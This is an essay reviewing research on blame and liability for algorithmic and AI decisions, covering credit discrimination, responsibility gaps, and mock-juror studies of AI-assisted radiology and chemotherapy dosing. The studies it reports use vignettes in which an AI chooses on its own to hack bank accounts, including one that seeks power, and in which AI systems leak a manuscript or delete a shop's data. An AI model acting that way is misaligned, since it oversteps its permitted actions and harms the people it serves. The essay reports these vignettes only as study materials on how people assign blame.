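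The bank's blame also depends on what it knows. If it never checks its model, it may be careless. If an audit reveals the 100 errors and the bank keeps the model because it is profitable, the bank still has no wish to harm group B, but it has chosen to let the harm continue. A person who then points out that the model has no motive is overlooking the bank's decision.

People react to choices of this kind. In *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments about companies choosing an algorithm for hiring or dismissing staff. The companies chose either an accurate algorithm that was biased by gender or an unbiased one that was less accurate. The choice affected how much participants condemned or admired the company, which in turn affected whether they would speak badly or well of it. Their approval of the unbiased algorithm depended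 on how much accuracy it gave up. Both options were algorithms, so the study does not test the deficit, but it suggests that using software does not necessarily protect a company from moral judgment when people know that someone chose it.

People also penalise unequal effects when nobody has mentioned prejudice, as spectators did in the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment with the two banks.

### The Apple Card

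The best-known complaint about a credit algorithm seems at first to contradict the idea that people are less angry at discrimination by an algorithm. In August 2019 Apple launched a credit card with the bank Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions. That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination and objected that customer service could not explain the algorithm. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak wrote that his limit was ten times his wife's and, as PaymentsJournal quotes him, that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction".

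The public anger led the New York State Department of Financial Services to investigate. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It looked for *disparate treatment*, the intentional use of a characteristic such as sex, and *disparate impact*, in which a neutral policy produces unequal outcomes. It found no unlawful discrimination of either kind. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the bank could give lawful reasons for its decision on each person who had complained to the department.

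Lenders assess each spouse's own credit record, and in some couples only one spouse was named on the mortgage or had several credit cards. Many of the couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal limits. The regulator did criticise Goldman Sachs for explaining its decisions badly and making customers wait six months to appeal. Within days of the first complaints, the bank had dropped the waiting period and raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'.

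The regulator used regression analysis, which can compare men and women with similar incomes, debts and credit histories. A model that does not use sex will tend to pass such a test, because it gives identical records the same result. It can still estimate women's risk wrongly, as the lender's model did in the audit by Coots and colleagues, so the finding does not establish that the algorithm was fair to women. In the example above, the same test could miss all 100 wrongly refused applicants. The published report does not give approval rates or average limits by sex, or show whether the bank's predictions were equally accurate for men and women. The New York State Department of Financial Services itself warns that lawful credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination.

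Strong anger at the Apple Card is consistent with the deficit, which means that people are less angry at an algorithm than they would be at a human in the same situation. Nobody knows how Twitter users would have responded if a Goldman Sachs employee had looked at a couple's file and offered the wife a twentieth of her husband's limit, but they could easily have been even angrier.

The experiments also give reason to expect anger at a company that uses an algorithm. Bigman and colleagues measured participants' outrage at AeonTech before and after the participants learned that the company had discriminated.

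| Who screened the applications | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiter | 11.4 | 60.2 | 48.7 |
| Algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 | 40.9 |

News of discrimination increased outrage less when an algorithm was responsible, which the researchers count as support for the deficit. But participants already disliked the use of an algorithm before the news, and they ended up no less angry at the company that used one (the final difference of four points was not significant). When another group compared two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm less harshly, by about five points out of 100. Using an algorithm therefore protects a company a little at most. The reaction to the Apple Card fits this, since many complaints were about the use of an algorithm that nobody could explain.

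The case does show that anger is a poor way to find discrimination. Two spouses can easily compare their credit limits, and a 20-fold difference is shocking even if their records explain it. But if a lender slightly overestimates the risk of all its female borrowers, they have no such comparison to make and would learn of the error only from an audit.

### When the law looks only for intent

The regulator in New York looked at effects as well as intent, but US federal credit rules no longer cover effects. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule of April 22, 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule also states that the Act does not recognise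 liability for disparate impact. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new wording, which makes neutral criteria unlawful only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic.

On this reading, the bank with the ratio of 0.70 has not broken the Act, even though its model wrongly refused 100 people. The CFPB argues mainly from the statute's wording, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex. The agency takes this to mean that the Act does not cover effects alone. It also worries that liability for effects could push lenders to balance applicants by race. Even if both arguments are right, an unintended loss can still be harmful.

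Because the CFPB's final rule on fair lending focuses on intent, it gives lenders little reason to look for unintended errors. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so the former CFPB official Brad Lipton goes too far in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* when he calls the rule an open invitation to big companies to discriminate by race.

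The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, and the rule doesn't affect state laws, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which supports the change. The article predicts that the largest effects will be on credit cards, car finance and personal loans. The courts may still overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a challenge by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers on October 29. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such suit.

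A legal test of intent could make the deficit matter more. In their last study, Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men about a lawsuit against AeonTech by women it had not hired. Support for holding the company liable averaged 66.6 out of 100 when the HR specialist had rated the women and 49.1 when the algorithm had. The instructions said the women had to show intentional prejudice, so participants who saw less of it in the algorithm were applying the test as given. They may have overlooked prejudice among the people who built or chose the algorithm. Under a test of effects, participants would have considered the women's ratings, which were equally low in both versions.

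### Outside hiring

All eight studies concern hiring, and participants judged what happened to someone else. Bigman and colleagues only "suspect" that the deficit extends to medical assessment and other fields. If their account of motive is right, the deficit should be largest where people readily suspect a human of prejudice. Lending is a plausible case. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, US credit managers relied on their own "judgment" about women's ability to handle money before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and women typically needed a man to co-sign. In medicine, the deficit may depend on the kind of error. A doctor who misses more melanomas on dark skin may seem badly trained rather than hostile, in which case people would be little angrier at him than at software that made the same error.

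Loan experiments by other researchers do not show weaker anger at algorithms, though they did not test for it directly. In the experiment by Mok and her colleagues, errors that affected only women lowered the model's ratings more than the analyst's. In the study by Renier and her colleagues, the wrongly refused mortgage involved no discrimination, so participants had no reason to suspect the human of prejudice. *Gender and Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) also uses a loan scenario, but it tests whether people whom a biased algorithm favours rate it more highly than people it disadvantages.

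Research on demographic pricing, in which a company charges different groups of customers different prices, gives some evidence of a similar effect among customers themselves. People consider such prices fairer when an algorithm sets them than when a human does, partly because they feel less judged. An interest rate is also a price, so a woman might accept a high rate more calmly from a model than from a loan officer. She would then be less likely to challenge the rate if the model had overestimated her risk.

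## How blame is divided between a person and an AI

Even if people are less angry at an algorithm, someone may still have to answer for what it did. Deciding who is harder when a person and an AI made the decision together. Suppose Nadia asks her bank for a loan. The bank's credit model, which another company developed, gives her a poor score because it counts a debt she has already repaid. The loan officer has a letter confirming the repayment but signs the refusal without opening it. Nadia borrows from another lender, which costs her an extra $3,000.

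### Causing a harm, deserving blame and owing money

Who caused Nadia's loss, who is to blame for it and who should pay for it are separate questions. Lawyers commonly test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act. Nadia would have got her loan if the model had used the right record or the officer had opened the letter, so the model and the officer both caused her loss. By the same test, the developer also caused it by building the model, and even Nadia caused it by choosing this bank.

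Blame requires more than helping to cause a harm. According to the *path model of blame*, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and two co-authors proposed in 2014, people who judge an unintended harm consider whether someone had an obligation to prevent it and was able to. The officer had a duty to check the file and could have done so. If the bank gave her only 40 seconds per application, she was less able to prevent the mistake, and the managers who set that pace deserve more of the blame. Nadia had no duty to check the bank's data, so she is not to blame for her loss, even though she helped cause it.

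Someone can also owe compensation without being to blame. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, so the bank might owe Nadia the $3,000 even if its managers did nothing wrong.

Laypeople draw similar distinctions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described to participants a user who told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it did. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI 62 for causing the losses and 47 for blame. They gave the user 82 for cause and 87 for blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

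### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create such gaps. His argument is roughly this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its behaviour.
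3. Therefore they are not responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic and that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, his argument is that the less people can control a technology or intervene in what it does, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

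The first premise is too strong. Nadia's bank could not have predicted that the model would get her record wrong, but it could have predicted that the model would get some records wrong and measured how often. People routinely blame each other on this basis. A surgeon who doesn't wash his hands can't know which patient he will infect, but he is still to blame when one dies. A responsibility gap remains only for errors that careful testing would have missed. In those cases there may be nobody to blame, as with some accidents, but the bank or the developer could still owe Nadia compensation.

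Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A *moral crumple zone* is a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Organisations often have a person approve what an automated system does. When something goes wrong, that person is the nearest human and the easiest to identify, so the blame falls on them, and the company and its technology escape most of it. If Nadia's loan officer had to sign 500 refusals a day, she could hardly have caught the error, but she could still be blamed because her name is on the letter.

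However, the person nearest to a failure is not necessarily a scapegoat. An officer who had the letter and ten minutes to read it deserves a good part of the blame. Before calling her a moral crumple zone, one would have to establish how much time, information and authority she had, which a report of who took the blame does not include.

Elish's prediction that a person will get too much blame is compatible with Matthias's view that nobody is to blame, because Elish was concerned with who gets blamed and Matthias with who deserves it. For example, a loan officer could lose her job over a refusal even if nobody deserves the blame for it.

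### Sharing a mistake with an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 online participants, that tested whom people hold responsible when nobody knows who made a mistake. In each study's scenario, a bank employee processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit then found the pair responsible for a mistake, but participants were not told which of them had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the employee. Some participants imagined being that employee, and others judged someone else.

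| Study and mistake | Who the employee was | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.81 | 40.81 | 0.24 |
| 2: falsified finances, leading to excessive loans | Someone else | 65.59 | 51.42 | 0.71 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Someone else | 64.96 | 53.83 | 0.60 |
| 3: loans that clients could not repay | The participant | 58.85 | 48.49 | 0.52 |
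| 4: discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.10 | 55.08 | 0.40 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | The participant | 55.64 | 45.30 | 0.46 |

The employee got a larger share in all six comparisons when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues call this *AI-induced human responsibility*. (They give 65.59 in their overview but 64.59 in their results, and the lower figure fits their other calculations better.)

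Six gaps in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain. The largest is about three times the smallest in standard deviations. Study 1's effect may be small partly because it used a single question, which is less reliable than the average of three questions used in the later studies. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, which would have meant publicly committing to their measures and analyses in advance. This gave them more freedom to choose analyses that favoured their idea, although they have published their data.

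Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by *perceived autonomy*, which is how free someone seems to be to choose what to do. An AI works within limits that people set, whereas a loan officer can question or override its output, so people hold her responsible. In the second study, participants also divided autonomy between the two teammates. The employee's share of autonomy was 17.62 points higher with an AI teammate, and each extra point of autonomy went with 0.30 points more responsibility. By this estimate, autonomy explains about 5.3 points (17.62 × 0.30), less than half of the average gap of 12.15 points in that study. The estimate may be too high, because participants rated autonomy after they had divided responsibility and may have wanted their answers to agree.

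In the fourth study, participants rated the AI as less able than a colleague to plan, remember, tell right from wrong and understand feelings. These ratings did not explain the gap in responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on autonomy rather than perceived mind, but they never measured both in the same study. Participants also compared the two teammates' autonomy but rated the mind of only one, the AI or the colleague, so the autonomy question was closer in form to the responsibility question.

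A slider measures shares of blame, so an employee's share can rise when she works with an AI even if people blame her no more than before. Suppose people would give her 60 points of blame whoever she worked with, a human colleague also 60, and an AI 40. Her share would be 60 out of 120, or 50%, with the colleague and 60 out of 100, or 60%, with the AI. That ten-point rise is about as large as the rise in these studies. To find out whether working with an AI makes people blame an employee more, researchers would have to let participants rate each teammate separately.

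Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants should have split responsibility equally because they had no good reason to favour either teammate. That would be right if the two had the same duties, but many people will assume that a bank expects its employee to check the AI's work and not the reverse. On that assumption, she failed to catch the mistake even if the AI made it, so it is reasonable to give her more than half of the responsibility. Giving her more than half would be wrong if she had no real chance to check, but participants could not know whether she did.

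The effect only partly overcomes people's tendency to excuse themselves, although the researchers describe it as strong enough to do so. In the fourth study, participants assigned 55.64 points to themselves but 64.10 to another employee in the same position. In the first study, they still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

### Following bad advice

A loan officer may also receive advice that she is free to ignore. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested how people punish someone who follows bad advice. In a preregistered experiment with real money, decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some received advice from either a person or GPT-4 to be selfish or to be generous. Then a representative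 sample of 633 Americans decided how much to punish each kind of choice. They could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

| What a selfish decision-maker had received | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 |
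| Generous advice from an AI | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by only about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it. Whether a person or an AI had given the advice made no detectable difference. For selfish advice, the 95% confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about a third of a point out of 20.

Leib and colleagues also asked participants to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. The selfish decision-maker got 64.3 points out of 100 after following an AI's advice and 62.2 after following a person's. The difference is in the same direction as AI-induced human responsibility, but it is small, and Leib and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory.

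The gap may be smaller because everyone knew who had made the choice. An adviser only recommends, so most of the responsibility stays with the person who decides, whoever advised her. Participants also could not punish the adviser, which may have led them to ignore where the advice came from. The result applies fairly well to an officer who knowingly follows a bad recommendation, but less well to Nadia's officer, who did not know that the score she trusted was wrong.

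### Who chose the harmful step

Carro and Lagnado described cases in which one party gives an instruction and another carries it out. In one version, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. In another, the user tells the AI to hack them. The researchers later swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants rated each party separately, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less.

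| Instruction | Who gave it, and who hacked | Blame for the one who gave it | Blame for the one who hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hack bank accounts" | Human, then AI | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| "Hack bank accounts" | AI, then human | 57.3 | 87.1 |
| "Make money" | Human, then AI | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| "Make money" | AI, then human | 25.9 | 93.9 |

These numbers support two claims that sound contradictory. People blame an AI more than its user when the AI chose the crime (73.8 against 49.7). They also blame an AI less than a human who did the same thing, in all four positions. A human who chose to hack got 93.9, for example, about 20 points more than the AI. (The researchers recruited separate samples for the original and swapped roles, so differences between the samples could account for some of the gap.)

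Like Nyilasy and colleagues, Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains much of this. A human who receives a criminal order can refuse, whereas people may think an AI has to obey. Carro and Lagnado also tested an AI that decided for itself to seek power and then hacked the accounts to get money. It had much more autonomy than an AI a user had asked to make money, but participants blamed it about as much, at 73.2. Who chose to break the law may have mattered more. When the instruction changed from "hack bank accounts" to "make money", the AI gained freedom, but the user was also no longer ordering a crime. Either change could explain why blame moved from the user to the AI.

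Another study added the AI's developer to the story. The developer had either skipped security tests or ignored tests showing that the AI could attack banks. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, even though it was further from the theft than the AI was. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, mostly when the user had only asked for money, and barely changed the AI's. The drop is more notable because the user in that version had also left the AI unsupervised, which gave participants an extra reason to blame the user.

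This is a reason to doubt that blame always falls on the nearest human, since people may hold the operator less responsible when they learn what a developer did wrong. A real operator benefits only if someone investigates the developer and publishes the findings, and in many disputes only the company could do that. Carro and Lagnado also see a challenge to the responsibility gap, since people readily hold developers responsible. That doesn't refute Matthias, because people can blame a developer who doesn't deserve it. The developer in this story was also careless, so the case doesn't involve a responsibility gap.

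Part of the fall in blame may come from having more parties to rate. In their last study, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, blame for the user fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although no other person was added to the scenario. If this extends to banks, a lender that describes its software as several interacting modules could make its staff seem less responsible, even if their work stayed the same.

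### Blame that the AI cannot bear

Under US law an AI is not a legal person, so a jury cannot find it at fault and it cannot pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues studied whom people blame instead when they learn this. They asked 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree to act as jurors, each in two of four cases. The cases involved a scammer who used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man who followed a weight-loss plan and damaged his kidneys, an AI that leaked an author's manuscript, and an AI that deleted a shop owner's data. None of the cases involved a clinical diagnosis or a loan decision.

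Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that had developed and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Jurors blamed the AI in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% of those about the data, where the AI had helped cause the harm. They blamed it in under 10% of judgments about the weight-loss case, where the AI's diet was safe and came with a warning. Jurors who attributed more thought or feeling to the AI systems they use every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

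The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. For the manuscript, three jurors had each first assigned 10% to the author, 35% to the user, 40% to the company and 15% to the AI, but their second answers were very different.

| Second answer | Author (victim) | User | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Juror B | 12% | 41% | 47% |
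| Juror C | 25% | 45% | 30% |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B raised every remaining share in proportion, so the company's 40 out of 85, for example, became about 47 out of 100. Juror C gave the author and the user much more than before and reduced the company's share.

Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when blame that people first gave to an AI moves to the user or the victim. How common it is depends on where the AI's share ought to go. If the company should take all of it, both B and C show leakage, and so do 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). If the shares should only grow in proportion, B shows none, and leakage occurs in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). (Two judgments drop out because they had put all the fault on the AI, which leaves no other shares to scale up.)

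The 73% depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer does for an employee. There are good arguments for this view, and one juror put it well: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." But someone who rejects it will see nothing wrong with juror B's answer. The 27% is better evidence that people shift blame towards the user and the victim, because it excludes mere rescaling. It amounts to about 7% of the 389 judgments that passed the comprehension check, since most judgments never blamed the AI.

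The experiment also has no comparison group of jurors who, like real jurors, never had the option of blaming the AI. Without one, it is unclear whether victims end up with more blame than they would in an ordinary trial, or whether some jurors changed their minds.

Leakage can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose the author lost $100,000 and the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault. He could recover $90,000 under juror A's answer and $75,000 under juror C's. If each defendant pays only for its own share and the user has no money, he gets $55,000 from the company under A's answer and $30,000 under C's. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose *joint and several liability* for careless companies and users, which would let the author collect all $75,000 from the company under C's answer. This would not help when blame leaks only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 71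 judgments.

In the last part of the experiment, the jurors saw how their percentages would determine the payout. Some learned of rules with sharp thresholds, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who bears any fault. These jurors moved their percentages across a threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned of such a rule. The average shift in the victim's favour was small, at 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Most jurors thus seem to have judged fault separately from who would get paid.

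### One refusal and three comparisons

Research on blame and AI often seems contradictory. Nguyen and colleagues cite two experiments on automated driving. In the one by Awad and colleagues, people blamed an automated driver less than the human who shared the driving when both made mistakes, while in the one by Franklin and colleagues, people blamed automated drivers more. Many findings are easier to reconcile when it is clear what the researchers compared, and we can test each comparison on Nadia's refusal.

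Some researchers compare an AI acting alone with a person acting alone. In one version of Nadia's case, the model refuses her automatically, and in the other an officer makes the same error without a model. People would probably blame the model less, as they did in the experiment by Renier and her colleagues. Swapping the roles in Carro and Lagnado's chain also suggests that people blame AI less. This pattern doesn't always hold, since Carro and Lagnado also cite a healthcare study in which people judged humans and AI about equally, and the driving studies in which they blamed the machine more.

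Nyilasy and colleagues compare a team of a person and an AI with a team of two people. In Nadia's case, the officer would work with either the model or a colleague, and an audit would find only that the team made a mistake. The officer's share of the blame would probably be about 7 to 14 points higher with the model. This fits the finding that people blame a machine less than a person for the same act, although it may look like the opposite of the algorithm aversion that people show elsewhere. If people blame the model less than they would a colleague, a larger share is left for the officer.

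Carro and Lagnado, like Nguyen and colleagues, mainly compare an AI with the people who make or use it, within a single case. If an investigation shows that the model used the wrong record, people may blame the model more than the officer, and they may blame the officer still less if they learn that the developer never tested the model. People could therefore assign the same officer most of the responsibility after the audit and much less after the investigation. One likely reason is that after the audit people have to guess who made the mistake, and they guess that it was the human. None of these researchers varied how much participants knew while keeping the rest of the case the same, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

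If Nadia sues, the model gets no share of the fault. Some statutes specify how developers and the companies using their systems should share it. Malpractice vignettes raise similar questions about doctors who use AI. Suppose a juror would have given 45% of the fault to the bank, 35% to the developer and 20% to the model. Scaling up the remaining shares gives the bank about 56% and the developer about 44%, and Nadia's share should stay at zero. But if the juror now decides that she should have checked her credit record before applying, and gives her 10%, she can recover only $2,700 of her $3,000, or nothing under a rule that bars recovery by any victim who is partly at fault.

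## How mock jurors judge doctors who used AI

Even if a jury cannot find an AI at fault, it may treat the AI's output as evidence. If a patient sues over a missed diagnosis, her lawyer can show the jury what the software displayed at the time. The patient's case should be stronger if the AI caught what the doctor missed, and the doctor's might be stronger if the AI missed it too. Researchers test this with *mock jurors*, members of the public who judge an invented lawsuit.

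### A missed bleed in the brain

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and four colleagues published the main experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist whose patient was suing. Of these, 652 read a case in which the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. The other 682 read a case in which he had missed a cancer in the chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

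The researchers assigned participants at random to one of five versions of the case. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist worked with an AI that either found the abnormality or missed it as well, and some of these participants also learned how often the AI is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

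| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case. When the AI had found it, the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient was about 18 percentage points higher than when the radiologist had no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share was about six points lower than with no AI, but with roughly 130 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

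Bernstein calls the extra liability an "AI penalty", but the experiment can't show that jurors judged the radiologist more harshly because the warning came from a machine. It had no version in which he overruled a human colleague who had spotted the bleed. Jurors might be just as hard on him for that. When Leib and colleagues studied selfish choices, people punished someone about as much for ignoring good advice from an AI as for ignoring it from a person.

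Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" that gets everything right. If so, jurors should give more weight to an AI's warning than to a colleague's, and correcting their belief should help the radiologist. There is some evidence that correcting it helps, because participants who learned the AI's error rates were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had contradicted it.

### What the error rates tell a juror

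An AI's *false discovery rate* is the share of its positive findings that are wrong, and its *false omission rate* is the share of its negative findings that are wrong. Both can differ greatly from the accuracy figures that hospitals and developers usually quote.

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 brain scans, of which 20 show a bleed. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 18 of the 20 bleeds. Its specificity is also 90%, so it clears 882 of the 980 scans without a bleed and wrongly flags the other 98.

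| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| AI clears the scan | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Of the AI's 116 flags, 98 are false alarms, a false discovery rate of 84%. Of the 884 scans it does not flag, 2 have bleeds, a false omission rate of about 0.2%. A juror who hears only that the AI is "90% accurate" may wrongly assume that nine out of ten flags are right. A radiologist who agreed with every flag would report 98 bleeds that did not exist. Once jurors know this, overruling the AI looks much less reckless.

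This does not explain why an error rate also helped the radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too. He had agreed with the AI, so learning that it makes mistakes should not have made him look better. A low false omission rate may have helped him by making the AI look reliable. In the example, 99.8% of the scans that the AI clears have no bleed, so a radiologist who also sees nothing on such a scan has strong grounds for believing there is no bleed. A bleed that both missed was probably hard to spot.

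The rates also depend on how common bleeds are among the patients. Suppose the same AI checks 1,000 emergency patients with stroke symptoms, 200 of whom have a bleed. It flags 180 of the bleeds and misses 20, and it also flags 80 scans without a bleed. The false discovery rate falls from 84% to 31% (80 ÷ 260), and the false omission rate rises from 0.2% to 2.7% (20 ÷ 740). Jurors therefore need the rate for patients like the one who is suing. A defence lawyer who quoted the 84% from routine scans in a case about an emergency patient would make the flag look far less reliable than it was.

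Even a false discovery rate of 84% doesn't justify ignoring a flag. In the first example, a flag raises the chance of a bleed from 2% to 16%, and the harm of missing a bleed far outweighs the time it takes to look at the scan again. The radiologist can reasonably cite the rate when a lawyer asks why he disagreed with the AI, but it is a poor explanation for not taking another look.

### Hindsight

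Unlike the radiologist, jurors know that the bleed was there. Knowing an outcome can make it seem more predictable than it was. This *hindsight bias* is a familiar problem in lawsuits over missed findings. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

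Hindsight alone cannot explain the AI penalty, because participants knew about the bleed in every version, including the one without AI. But hindsight could still make the flag seem like stronger evidence than it was. Jurors hear about one flag that turned out to be right, while the radiologist in the first example had to deal with 116, most of them false alarms, with no indication of which were correct.

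Part of the penalty is a fair inference, though. At the time, the radiologist who got a flag had a warning that the radiologist without AI did not. To separate this from hindsight, a juror could ask herself what she would think if the scan had turned out clean. If she would still say that he should have looked again, her complaint is about how he worked. If she thinks he should have reported a bleed just because the AI did, she has to accept that he should also have reported bleeds in the 98 healthy patients.

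Researchers could test how much of the penalty comes from hindsight by hiding the outcome from some participants. In the malpractice experiments described here, the patient is always harmed, because otherwise there would be no lawsuit to judge.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and his colleagues then tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug used against blood clots, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

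In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it twice, first without the AI and then with its result. Participants decided whether he had met his duty of care. Of the 142 people in the single-read group, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) in the double-read group. On these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 11 to 33 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says that jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single read. The counts give 41%.)

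In both versions, the radiologist contradicted the AI, which had flagged the scan as abnormal. Jurors therefore cannot have judged the single read more harshly because it looked like "passive deference to the machine", as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests it may.

The two versions differ in how many times the radiologist read the scan and in whether he formed a view before seeing the AI's result. The researchers acknowledge that either difference could explain the gap. Testing a version in which he read the scan twice after the flag would help separate the two explanations. Penn State notes that the study did not explore the jurors' reasons. The jurors may have given him credit for extra effort or independent thinking, or they may have concluded that a bleed he missed twice must have been hard to see.

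A duty of care concerns how carefully a doctor works, so it is reasonable to judge the more careful radiologist less harshly, even though that radiologist missed the bleed both times. The 52.9% is also close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI. So reading the scan first may remove most of the penalty for contradicting a correct AI, although this compares two separate groups of people. AJMC (2026), a US publication on managed care, points out that it is unknown whether double reading also helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

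The 22-point gap among individuals could be larger among juries. If courts drew juries of twelve at random from people like these participants, and the jurors voted before discussing the case, at least seven would side with the patient in about 94% of juries after a single read and about 47% after a double read. Discussion could change those majorities, and so could testimony from each side's medical experts in a real trial. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but settlements depend partly on what both sides expect a jury to do.

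### Following advice about treatment

A doctor faces a different difficulty when an AI recommends a treatment that conflicts with standard care. Some legal scholars had argued that malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who followed unusual advice from an AI would be taking a legal risk. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors would agree.

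Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI advised either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard one of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected this advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less liability.

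Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers asked German physicians as well as members of the public. The table sorts the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

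| Who judged | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | High dose, as the AI advised | High dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
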